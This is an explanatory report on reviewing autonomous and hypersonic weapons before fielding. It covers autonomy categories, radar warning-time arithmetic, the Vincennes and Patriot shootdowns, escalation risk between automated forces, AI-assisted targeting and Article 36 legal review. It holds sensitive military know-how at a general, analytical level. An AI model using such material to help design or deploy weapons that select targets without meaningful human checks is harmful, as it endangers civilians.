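# Review before deployment for autonomous and hypersonic weapons: legal, ethical and strategic checks and what stands in their way

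## What review before deployment means and which weapons it concerns

Review before deployment means the checks a state makes on a new weapon before issuing it to military units, a step called fielding or deployment. Lawyers may examine whether international law permits the weapon's use, and soldiers may fire it on a range to see whether it works. Less often, officials consider whether their country should use such a weapon at all, or how a rival is likely to react.

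Recent debate about such reviews centres on two kinds of weapon. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, which leaves defenders little time to respond. Some models of both kinds are already in service, so a proposal to delay deployment until a review is complete can only apply to the rest. The United States publishes far more about its weapons programmes than Russia or China do, so most of what outsiders know about review procedures concerns American ones.

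### From requirement to fielding

A weapon normally starts as a requirement, a statement by the armed forces of a capability they need. Engineers then develop prototypes, testers try them, factories begin production, and units receive the weapon. Abandoning the project at the requirement stage wastes some studies and staff time, and abandoning it in development writes off the prototypes as well. Once production starts, the state has signed large contracts and a manufacturer has hired people to fulfil them. By the time of fielding, soldiers have trained on the new weapon and may have handed in the old one. Reviewers can judge only intentions at the requirement stage. They learn more as the project advances, but most of the money has been spent by the time they have good test data.

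Dark Eagle, the US Army's truck-launched hypersonic missile, went through all these stages, though not in that order. *Dark Eagle US hypersonic missile enters production* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) dates the project to 2017. The Army planned three flight tests before fielding a first battery in fiscal year 2023. According to *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, the booster rocket failed in October 2021 before the glider could separate, and a test of the whole missile reportedly failed in June 2022. The Army and the Navy, which share the missile, paused production until it passed a test. It first flew its full course in June 2024, and did so from the Army's own launcher that December.

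Production and fielding then overtook testing. On 31 March 2026 the Army awarded a $2.7 billion contract for development and production. Cranny-Evans estimates that this would buy at most 67 missiles, at about $40 million each. By the end of November Frank Lozano, the general in charge of the Army's missile purchases, was saying of the first battery "It is fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. But operational tests, in which typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions, had months to run. In *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote that it had too little data to judge whether the system is effective and did not expect enough until those tests end in the second quarter of fiscal year 2027 (January to March). Some of the units taking on Dark Eagle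 will meanwhile give up their current HIMARS rocket launchers, which makes it even harder to reject the missile late.

The start of the process was just as loosely defined, with no point at which the weapons' purpose was clear and the money was still uncommitted. Sayler (2024) noted in *Hypersonic Weapons* that, as of February, the Pentagon had no formally established acquisition programme for any hypersonic weapon, a sign that it might not yet have approved the missions the missiles were for. The Army had put Dark Eagle on a rapid fielding track six months earlier. In the spring of 2025 it ordered launchers for a third battery, although by January 2026 the Navy had still not finalised the missile they are to fire.

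Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous systems before formal development, when stopping is still fairly cheap, and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the laboratory work and field experiments that come before the first approval, Breaking Defense reported. A missile is more or less finished when it leaves the factory, but an autonomous weapon can change after soldiers have it. The directive requires further testing if the way the weapon operates changes, for instance through machine learning.

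### What reviewers can ask

Reviewers can ask a weapon's sponsors whether it is lawful, whether it works, whether it is ethical to use, and whether it makes war more likely. States with review systems routinely check legality and performance, but they seldom require anyone to answer the ethical or strategic question before fielding the weapon.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and the answers can conflict. The Pentagon's testers will grade Dark Eagle on effectiveness, suitability for its users and ability to survive enemy action, but not on how Chinese leaders would interpret a launch. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, describes the worry that hypersonic strikes on an enemy's critical assets early in a conventional war could look like the prelude to a nuclear attack, and so provoke a nuclear launch. The better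 the missile is at destroying command posts, the stronger that worry becomes. Sayler raises the effect of hypersonic weapons on strategic stability, but only as a question that members of Congress might ask the Pentagon, and they are not required to ask it.

### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the public argument about "killer robots" goes wrong because people use one term for several kinds of machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons explains that the Pentagon sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does, and much less by how advanced the technology is.

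*Automated* weapons, which react to a fixed trigger in a fixed way, are at the bottom of the scale, and the Pentagon's scheme does not include them. A landmine, for example, explodes under enough weight, no matter who steps on it.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous. Someone picks the target and fires, and the guidance system does the rest. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 were also semi-autonomous. The Switchblade is an American loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air, then dives on its target and explodes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (2026), an operator did most of the flying, and the drone could keep pursuing the chosen target if it lost its data link.

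An *operator-supervised* weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, works this way in its automatic mode because a crew aiming by hand would be too slow.

An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can do this without modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, has arguably met the definition since the early 1990s. Its operator chooses where and when it searches, but not which radar it attacks.

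Russia's V2U drone is a more ambitious but less clear case. Ukrainian intelligence described the drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, choose and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the confusion arises because CSIS's standard for autonomy is much stricter than the Pentagon's definition. CSIS has in mind a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS and works out how to strike.

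The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also blurred, which matters because the category decides how much scrutiny a weapon gets in review. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still pursuing the group the commander chose or have begun choosing targets themselves.

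A weapon's autonomy in use can depend as much on its operators' orders as on its engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as a weapon that an operator supervises, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each attack, so in practice soldiers have used it as a semi-autonomous weapon. New settings and procedures could make it more autonomous without there being a new drone to review. There is a similar dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2. Its manufacturer says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but some analysts called it fully autonomous because of its use in Libya without a data link, which a United Nations report described in 2021.

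CSIS would widen the definition further to include the software that assigns targets to drones, as well as the drones themselves. The Pentagon has a chance to consider this because President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Hypersonic weapons and who has them

The hypersonic missiles that worry people fly faster than Mach 5, or about a mile a second, and spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere, where they can use their shape to manoeuvre. The Centre for Military Studies' *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (2026) takes this strict definition from the US Congressional Budget Office. The warheads of long-range ballistic missiles have exceeded Mach 5 for decades, but they do not meet the definition because they spend most of their flight outside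 the atmosphere.

Hypersonic weapons come in two main types. A *boost-glide vehicle* rides up on a rocket, separates, and glides to its target without power, changing course on the way. A *hypersonic cruise missile* stays under power, using a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. A glider differs from a ballistic warhead in that the defender cannot predict where it is going, though the defender would probably detect the launch in either case. The glider does not arrive sooner, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons points out.

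By early December 2026 there was good evidence that four states had fielded boost-glide weapons. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had activated two long-range missiles carrying Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider. China has deployed the DF-17, a medium-range missile that can carry a glider between 1,500 and 2,000 kilometres. Japan followed on 31 March 2026, issuing its Type-25 Hyper Velocity Gliding Projectile to a unit at Camp Fuji, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, March 31, 2026* (2026). The United States was the last of the four, with Dark Eagle, which has a reported range of 1,725 miles and carries no nuclear warhead. This evidence shows that units have the weapons, but not how well they would work in a war, as the state of Dark Eagle's testing makes clear.

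Less is documented about hypersonic cruise missiles. Russia has fired one, Zircon, at Ukraine, according to I-Connect007's trade column *Defense Speak Interpreted*. It has also fired Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that often appears in lists of hypersonic weapons, though many analysts leave it out. Japan expects to finish developing a scramjet missile by 2031, Janes reports.

Outside these states, the evidence for working hypersonic weapons is mostly claims. North Korea says it has them after tests in 2022 and 2024, and Geopolitical Monitor's *Backgrounder* notes that Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen also claim to have them. All three have reasons to exaggerate. Australia, India and several European countries have development programmes, according to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute.

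### Why the two families come up together

Analysts discuss autonomous and hypersonic weapons together because both limit human decision-making, although a drone that hunts radars and a missile that glides at Mach 5 have little in common as machines. Autonomy removes the human from the decision to fire. A hypersonic missile leaves people on the other side less time to decide, which creates demand for autonomy.

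A hypersonic glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground-based radar detects it later. The defender then has less time to weigh a response and perhaps, Sayler writes, only a single chance to intercept. Some analysts doubt that the present American command system could process data fast enough to use even that chance. Others have suggested that future command systems may need autonomous functions to cope. A state that follows this suggestion would be automating part of its defence in response to a rival's faster missiles.

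So far this is an inference by commentators, and Sayler mentions it in a footnote. It also applies best to defence and command systems, which are very different from the attack drones that dominate the debate on autonomous weapons. Demand for autonomy in those drones comes from jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. A drone that can complete its attack alone is still useful when that happens. CSIS adds that a typical strike with a single small drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people. Autonomous weapons would be spreading even without hypersonic missiles, though probably less in air defence.

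### Deliberate restraint

A review is worth holding only if the state might act on an unwelcome answer. A state shows deliberate restraint when it could field a weapon but chooses to delay it, limit its use, or not deploy it. Klare calls for such restraint, including steps that one state takes alone.

A delay or limit counts as restraint only if the state chose it. Dark Eagle reached its first battery more than two years late, but the causes were failed flights and trouble at the contractor's factory, and the Army wanted the missile throughout. The rule that an operator must approve each Altius strike is closer to restraint, at least where the drone could strike without approval. So is the American policy of keeping nuclear warheads off hypersonic missiles, which makes the missiles harder to build because a conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target. But a state can also lift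 a limit it sets for itself. In 2020 journalists noticed that the US Air Force had asked industry for ideas on heat shielding for a glider of intercontinental range, which many took as a hint of nuclear plans. The Air Force withdrew the request, and senior officials said that the Pentagon remained committed to a non-nuclear role for these weapons.

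## How much time fast weapons leave for human decision

A crew can't begin deciding how to respond to a missile until a sensor detects it. For a radar on a ship or on the ground, the first limit on detection range is the curve of the Earth, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines. The radar therefore detects a low-flying missile later than a high-flying one, and the missile's speed determines how long the crew then has to decide.

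### Working out the warning time

The greatest distance at which a radar can detect a missile is roughly

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. Each square root stands for the distance from one of them to the horizon. Plain geometry makes that distance √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers put in a radius a third larger than the real one, and the factor 4.12 follows.

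For a ship's radar 20 metres above the water and a missile skimming the waves at 10 metres, the formula gives a maximum detection range of 4.12 × (4.47 + 3.16), or about 31 kilometres. A supersonic missile flying at 0.85 kilometres a second (Mach 2.5) covers that distance in 37 seconds. At 1.7 kilometres a second (Mach 5), it would take 18 seconds.

The 18-second case is a limit rather than a forecast, because a missile would struggle to sustain Mach 5 in the dense air at sea level. Scramjet missiles cruise much higher, where the air is thin, so they come over the horizon far sooner. The table applies the formula to several cases, all with the same ship's radar. The last row uses the full geometry of a ballistic arc because the short formula fails at such heights.

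| Incoming missile | Height | Speed | Detectable from | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 10 m | 0.85 km/s | 31 km | 37 seconds |
| Sea-skimmer at Mach 5 (limiting case) | 10 m | 1.7 km/s | 31 km | 18 seconds |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 25 km | 1.7 km/s | 670 km | 6½ minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 40 km | 3 km/s | 840 km | under 5 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead on an 8,100 km flight | about 1,250 km | varies | 3,700 km | 12 to 13 minutes |

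These times are upper limits, since a real radar may lack the power to detect a small object at the horizon. The low-flying supersonic missile leaves the crew about a tenth as much time as the hypersonic cruise missile does. The glider gives the defender less warning than the ballistic warhead, which climbs so high that the same radar could detect it more than twice as early.

### Whether hypersonic missiles really arrive sooner

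Nuclear powers have faced ballistic warheads faster than Mach 5 since the late 1950s. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass on identical rockets to find out what a glider adds. They modelled the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. They set its lift-to-drag ratio, which governs how far it can glide, at 2.6, the value Acton (2015) estimated in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* from Pentagon data on the HTV-2's test flights.

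The simulated glider began its glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at 6.1 kilometres a second. Drag then slowed it all the way to the target. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic warhead avoids this drag by flying through space, but on an ordinary trajectory it has to climb more than 1,000 kilometres and come down again. Because of this longer path, the glider arrives slightly sooner. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a flatter and shorter arc, arrives before the glider, and its lead grows with distance.

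Over intercontinental ranges, the flight times of hypersonic and ballistic missiles differ by only minutes. All the flights last between 15 and 35 minutes, so hypersonic missiles do not arrive in a fraction of the usual time, as is popularly believed. Tracy and Wright conclude that hypersonic missiles are slower than ballistic ones at these ranges, but that is too sweeping, because the glider in their own study was faster than a ballistic missile on an ordinary trajectory.

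They also tested the claim that gliders evade early-warning systems. American and Russian satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the hot exhaust of a rocket, including a glider's booster. Friction then heats the glider to well over 1,000 degrees, so it keeps glowing. If a glider starts its glide at 6 kilometres a second, the older type of American satellite, first deployed in the 1970s, could track it for the first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum range. A newer type could track it almost to the end. After the newer satellite lost it, the glider could travel at most another 400 kilometres forward or 200 to the side, which would limit it to an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

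Older satellites may give less warning in a regional war, which Tracy and Wright did not model. Their glider becomes too dim for these satellites to detect when it slows to 3.5 kilometres a second, at a height of about 37 kilometres, with roughly 1,800 kilometres of range left. A glider built for that distance, about the range of China's DF-17, might never need to go faster, so an older satellite could detect its launch but not the rest of its flight. A ship's radar could detect it about 810 kilometres away, just under four minutes before it arrived if it kept its speed.

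Hypersonic weapons shorten warning time for only some countries. A country loses time if it has no early-warning satellites, gets no prompt warning from an ally, and must wait for its own radar. The United States and Russia would not lose time in an attack on each other, because their satellites would detect the launch of either a ballistic missile or a hypersonic glider. Where satellite warning is available, commanders mostly lose information. Because a glider can turn, a commander may know for 20 minutes that something is coming but learn only in the last few where it will land, or only on impact whether it is nuclear. Chierici writes in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that people facing a hypersonic missile have virtually no window to verify the threat. The warning times support this for a missile flying at wave height, but hardly for a glider that satellites have tracked since launch.

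### What people have to do in that time

Someone has to notice the radar track, identify it, decide whether to fire, and fire, all early enough for the interceptor to reach the missile. Suppose a ship's crew wants to destroy the supersonic sea-skimmer at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second. The missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark 31 seconds after it crosses the horizon, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, which leaves 26 seconds for all four steps. If the missile flew at Mach 5, the crew would have about ten seconds.

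Machines can make detection and firing much faster. Identification is harder to speed up because the best evidence often depends on other people. A crew can call an aircraft on the radio, but the pilot has to hear the call, realise who it is for and answer. The crew can also check a flight timetable, but this helps only if someone has one to hand and the flight is on time.

One option is to make the decision earlier. The captain of a ship with a Phalanx gun decides whether to switch it to automatic mode, and can base that decision on whether any friendly aircraft are nearby. This is still human judgment, and the captain may have hours for it. But the decision is based on the kinds of situations the captain has imagined, and the gun will treat an unforeseen case like any other.

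The usual compromise is an operator-supervised weapon, which a person can stop. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated systems, weakens this safeguard because it can lead operators to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm. A veto also does little good if the operator sees only the machine's conclusion and has no separate evidence to check it against. Operators also have more reason to let the weapon fire than to stop it, since wrongly stopping it may get them killed within a minute, and they can defend a wrongful firing by saying that the system classified the target as hostile.

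ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that automation bias and short decision windows "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". "Systematically" overstates the evidence. Chierici describes a US Air Force exercise in which officers fought a simulated war twice, once with an AI that suggested courses of action. With the AI, they handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many workable solutions, and by the Air Force's own analysis errors were about as common as when people worked alone. Some officers hesitated when a suggestion looked odd, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, they were planning operations, not responding to an incoming missile.

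### Two wartime failures

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew suspected that the plane was an F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military transponder signal, which he had apparently picked up from another aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not reply to radio warnings, several of which were sent on a military frequency that it could not receive. Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

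Navy investigators later examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed the airliner climbing steadily along its normal route. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles seven minutes after the airliner took off and about three minutes and forty seconds after he learned it might be a threat. The investigators blamed stress and what they called scenario fulfilment, in which people fit new information to the story they already expect.

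The Vincennes seems to be a poor example of automation bias, though Chierici cites it as one, because the automated system had the aircraft's height right and the crew mentally overrode it. Design contributed to the error. The displays gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The case is evidence against the assumption that putting a person in charge makes a weapon safe. It does not show that a shortage of time alone caused the error. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft over the same minutes and judged it no threat, although he did not have a gun battle to deal with.

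The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify targets and fire at them by itself, though operators can intervene. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working, and the battery had no link to its headquarters, which might have identified the jet correctly. The operators believed a missile was heading for them and fired. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

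When the Patriot's software mislabeled a returning jet as an incoming missile, the operators seemed to have almost no time to ask questions. They would have had time if the software had identified the jet correctly, so the error took away the minutes they needed to discover it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for the massed missile attacks the designers had in mind.

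In the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the Patriot software had recognised every missile but mistaken just one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine true ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. Operators cannot detect this error rate from the console, where every alarm looks the same and each engagement lasts seconds.

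The shootdowns are good evidence that a formal power to intervene can have no effect in practice. They don't establish that people working alone would have done better, since nobody knows how many friendly aircraft unaided crews would have hit or how many missiles they would have missed. They also don't prove that the problem can't be fixed, since some of its causes, such as the missing link to headquarters, were ordinary faults that the Army could correct. How well tests could have exposed the other causes in advance depends on whether testers think to fly as many friendly aircraft past the battery as it would encounter in war.

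### When two automated forces meet

Both accidents involved one side's weapons, but another danger arises if rival forces each automate their reactions. For example, a patrol drone might switch on its radar near a border, and the other side's system might classify this as preparation for an attack and jam the radar. If the drone's software treated jamming as hostile, the drone would fire at the jammer, and coastal batteries would fire back. Every machine would have followed rules that its own side had tested and approved, but nobody would have tested the two sets together, because neither state would share its software with the other.

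Such an exchange grows or shrinks depending on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 50% more forceful than the one before, the tenth is 58 times as forceful as the original act, whereas if every response is 20% weaker, the tenth has only about 11% of the original force. This is true at any speed, but speed determines whether anyone can step in before the tenth response, which might come after ten seconds between machines and after ten days between governments.

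Commentators often compare this to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the American market regulators' inquiry, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and the index regained most of the loss.

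The crash shows that programs with individually harmless rules can do damage in combination, and too quickly for people to follow. The comparison does not extend to the recovery, because two hostile forces have no common operator to pause them both and no way to undo a missile strike. In the crash, buyers and sellers shared an exchange with the authority to halt them all at once, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades.

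In other respects, escalation is easier to contain in war than in the market. Trading programs deal with each other thousands of times a second, while missiles take minutes to fly and batteries run out of them. A state can also program its weapons to hold fire when they are only being jammed, though it would lose some of them. There is no public record of two armed forces escalating in this way, so the argument relies on reasoning and an imperfect comparison with trading. The risk still worries people who favour military AI. Klare quotes the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 urged faster adoption of the technology but also warned of "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". In 2019 Klare asked Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan said it was the one area where he would pause.

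### Targeting faster than people can check

In the cases so far, the enemy's weapons or the fear of them set the pace. An attacker choosing targets can set its own pace, and software can make that pace very fast. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the American military's use of AI in targeting drew wide attention in 2026. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. If a team needed half an hour to check each target, 21 teams would have to work around the clock. Planners can prepare many targets in advance, but somebody must then confirm that the old information is still true.

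Good Morning America (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that AI gave the United States an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles". Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours using AI to help select targets because it processes huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that "AI supporting the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) must be kept distinct from AI controlling it. The distinction is sound in principle, but the Patriot operators were also nominally in control of their system.

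Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern also covered AI that only recommends targets, which falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but can still lead people to approve targets in a hurry.

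The hearing was probably the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list included no serving officer or Pentagon official who could have said how long analysts spend on each target. The testimony is therefore informed opinion about a risk. Data on how many minutes analysts spend checking each target would settle the matter, but none has been published.

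The hearing took place amid concern about a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the school, which stood next to a Revolutionary Guards base, and killed at least 150 people, most of them children. According to Just Security, a preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted system had contributed, though officials called this unlikely.

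AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is still disputed. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings of its probe, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, a CNN story carried in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In September, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The investigation listed overreliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts, so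 the newsletter's headline considerably overstates the finding.

The evidence that the data was old is much stronger. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Analysts could not update all their information before the strikes began. The target was stationary, and no incoming missile forced anyone to approve it within seconds. The United States had most of a decade to correct the entry, and it chose the day the attack would start.

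## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Legal review is the only check on new weapons that a widely ratified treaty requires states to make. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which includes other military equipment and the ways forces fight with it.

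### Which states have to review

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and Japan, three of the four states with a boost-glide weapon in service. The United States, the fourth, is not a party, but it has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes a US Navy instruction that forbids acquiring or fielding any weapon without a legal review.

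The American government treats legal reviews of new weapons as its own policy. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, quotes its statement that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel, also outside the protocol, praises legal reviews but does not call them a duty. A government that treats reviews only as policy can change that policy without breaking any treaty.

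The ICRC argues that states outside Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons. These states have ratified the Geneva Conventions, whose first article obliges them to respect the laws of war and ensure that others do, and they can hardly do that without checking their weapons. Buchan accepts this argument but concludes that it requires a state to check a weapon only before fielding it, and only against the laws of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers every international rule that binds the state. On Buchan's reading, the United States could develop and buy a weapon before any lawyer reviewed it.

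### What lawyers review and what they receive

The Stockholm peace research institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine national procedures. It is based on governments' answers to a questionnaire, so it reports how each system is supposed to run. A review usually starts with a request from the people who want the weapon. In the Netherlands, for example, the armed service concerned writes to the review commission's secretary. Reviewers in Norway and Sweden can also open a case themselves, which helps if a programme's managers don't think of what they are buying as a weapon.

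A weapon counts as new if the state has not had it before, even if another army has used it for decades. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusions. It must review an existing weapon again if a modification changes the weapon's function, or if the state joins a treaty that may affect it.

Software that only suggests targets is a borderline case. In its war with Hamas, Israel used Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters and Gospel to pick out buildings, while human analysts and officers made the final decisions. Buchan argues that both need review as means of warfare because they feed directly into attacks. American policy, however, requires review only of weapons and weapon systems, and in 2017 the Army still limited a "weapon system" to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage. Under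 a definition like that, the targeting software that worried witnesses in Congress could reach units without a legal review.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon need a file on it. Lawand's list includes a technical description, the kinds of target the weapon is for, its accuracy, its failure rate and the area it affects. Doctors should estimate how large the wounds will be, how many of the wounded are likely to die, and whether a reasonably equipped field hospital could treat them. Scientists should estimate how long any damage to the environment would last. The reviewers should also be able to order their own tests. Belgium's reviewers have drawn on trials in which engineers fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body, and then recommended safe firing distances.

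The Dutch reviewers do not usually consider reliability, because procurement officials already check it for the soldiers' safety. This omission matters little for a rifle that sometimes jams, but an autonomous weapon that malfunctions may attack the wrong target, so its reliability is also a legal matter.

### The legal tests

Lawyers first look for a rule against the particular weapon. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, among others, but each treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Two states can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. New Zealand has joined the convention against cluster munitions and must apply it in its reviews, while Pentagon policy in 2017 described cluster munitions as legitimate weapons with distinct advantages.

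If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to general rules. One forbids weapons whose nature is to cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and it protects soldiers as well as civilians. Reviewers weigh the expected wounds against the military purpose. States used similar reasoning when they gave up small explosive projectiles in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. They declared that disabling an enemy soldier was enough and that a weapon that uselessly aggravated the wound went beyond any legitimate aim.

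Another rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or if nobody can limit its effects. The lawyers judge only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon against civilians.

The protocol also forbids weapons likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must meet all three conditions, so the threshold is high. The United States appears to have objected persistently enough to the customary version of this rule not to be bound by it.

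The last check is the Martens clause, which first appeared in a treaty in 1899. It provides that where no treaty applies, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". According to Lawand's guide, reviewers should consider whether a weapon in itself contravenes these principles, even if no other rule forbids it. That could matter a great deal for a weapon that picks out people to kill, because many people object to such weapons however accurate they are.

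Buchan rejects this reading and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States took a similar view in 2015, telling other governments that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The International Court of Justice affirmed the clause's continuing importance in 1996, but that does not settle whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon. National practice gives Buchan some support. Belgium's reviewers keep the clause in mind without applying it separately, and New Zealand's do not specifically consider it.

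### Who decides, and what a refusal does

In the Netherlands, a working group investigates the weapon and drafts an opinion. A commission chaired by the Chief of Defence approves the draft, and the defence minister then makes a decision that binds the armed forces. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers from the three services write the advice, the experts they consulted confirm the facts in it, and another lawyer checks it. British lawyers do not review nuclear weapons, because the government ratified Additional Protocol I on the understanding that it would not apply to such weapons.

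Australia's 2005 rules made the head of the defence force's legal service responsible for reviews and for keeping a register of every one. The Australian Department of Defence requires a review of any new or materially modified weapon before it enters service, and consultation with lawyers at each formal decision point. This guards against discovering a legal problem late in development better than the American arrangement does. The original American instruction of 1974 required the review before the first production contract, but by 2017 Pentagon policy generally did not specify a stage.

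A committee like the Dutch one brings doctors, engineers and lawyers together, but it is chaired by an officer who commands the forces that asked for the weapon. Sweden's reviewers are more independent, since they sit outside the government and report to it once a year. But they have less power, because their decisions are advisory and the authority that wanted the weapon can appeal to the government. In New Zealand, by contrast, the reviewer is a legal director inside the defence force, whose refusal is binding and cannot be appealed.

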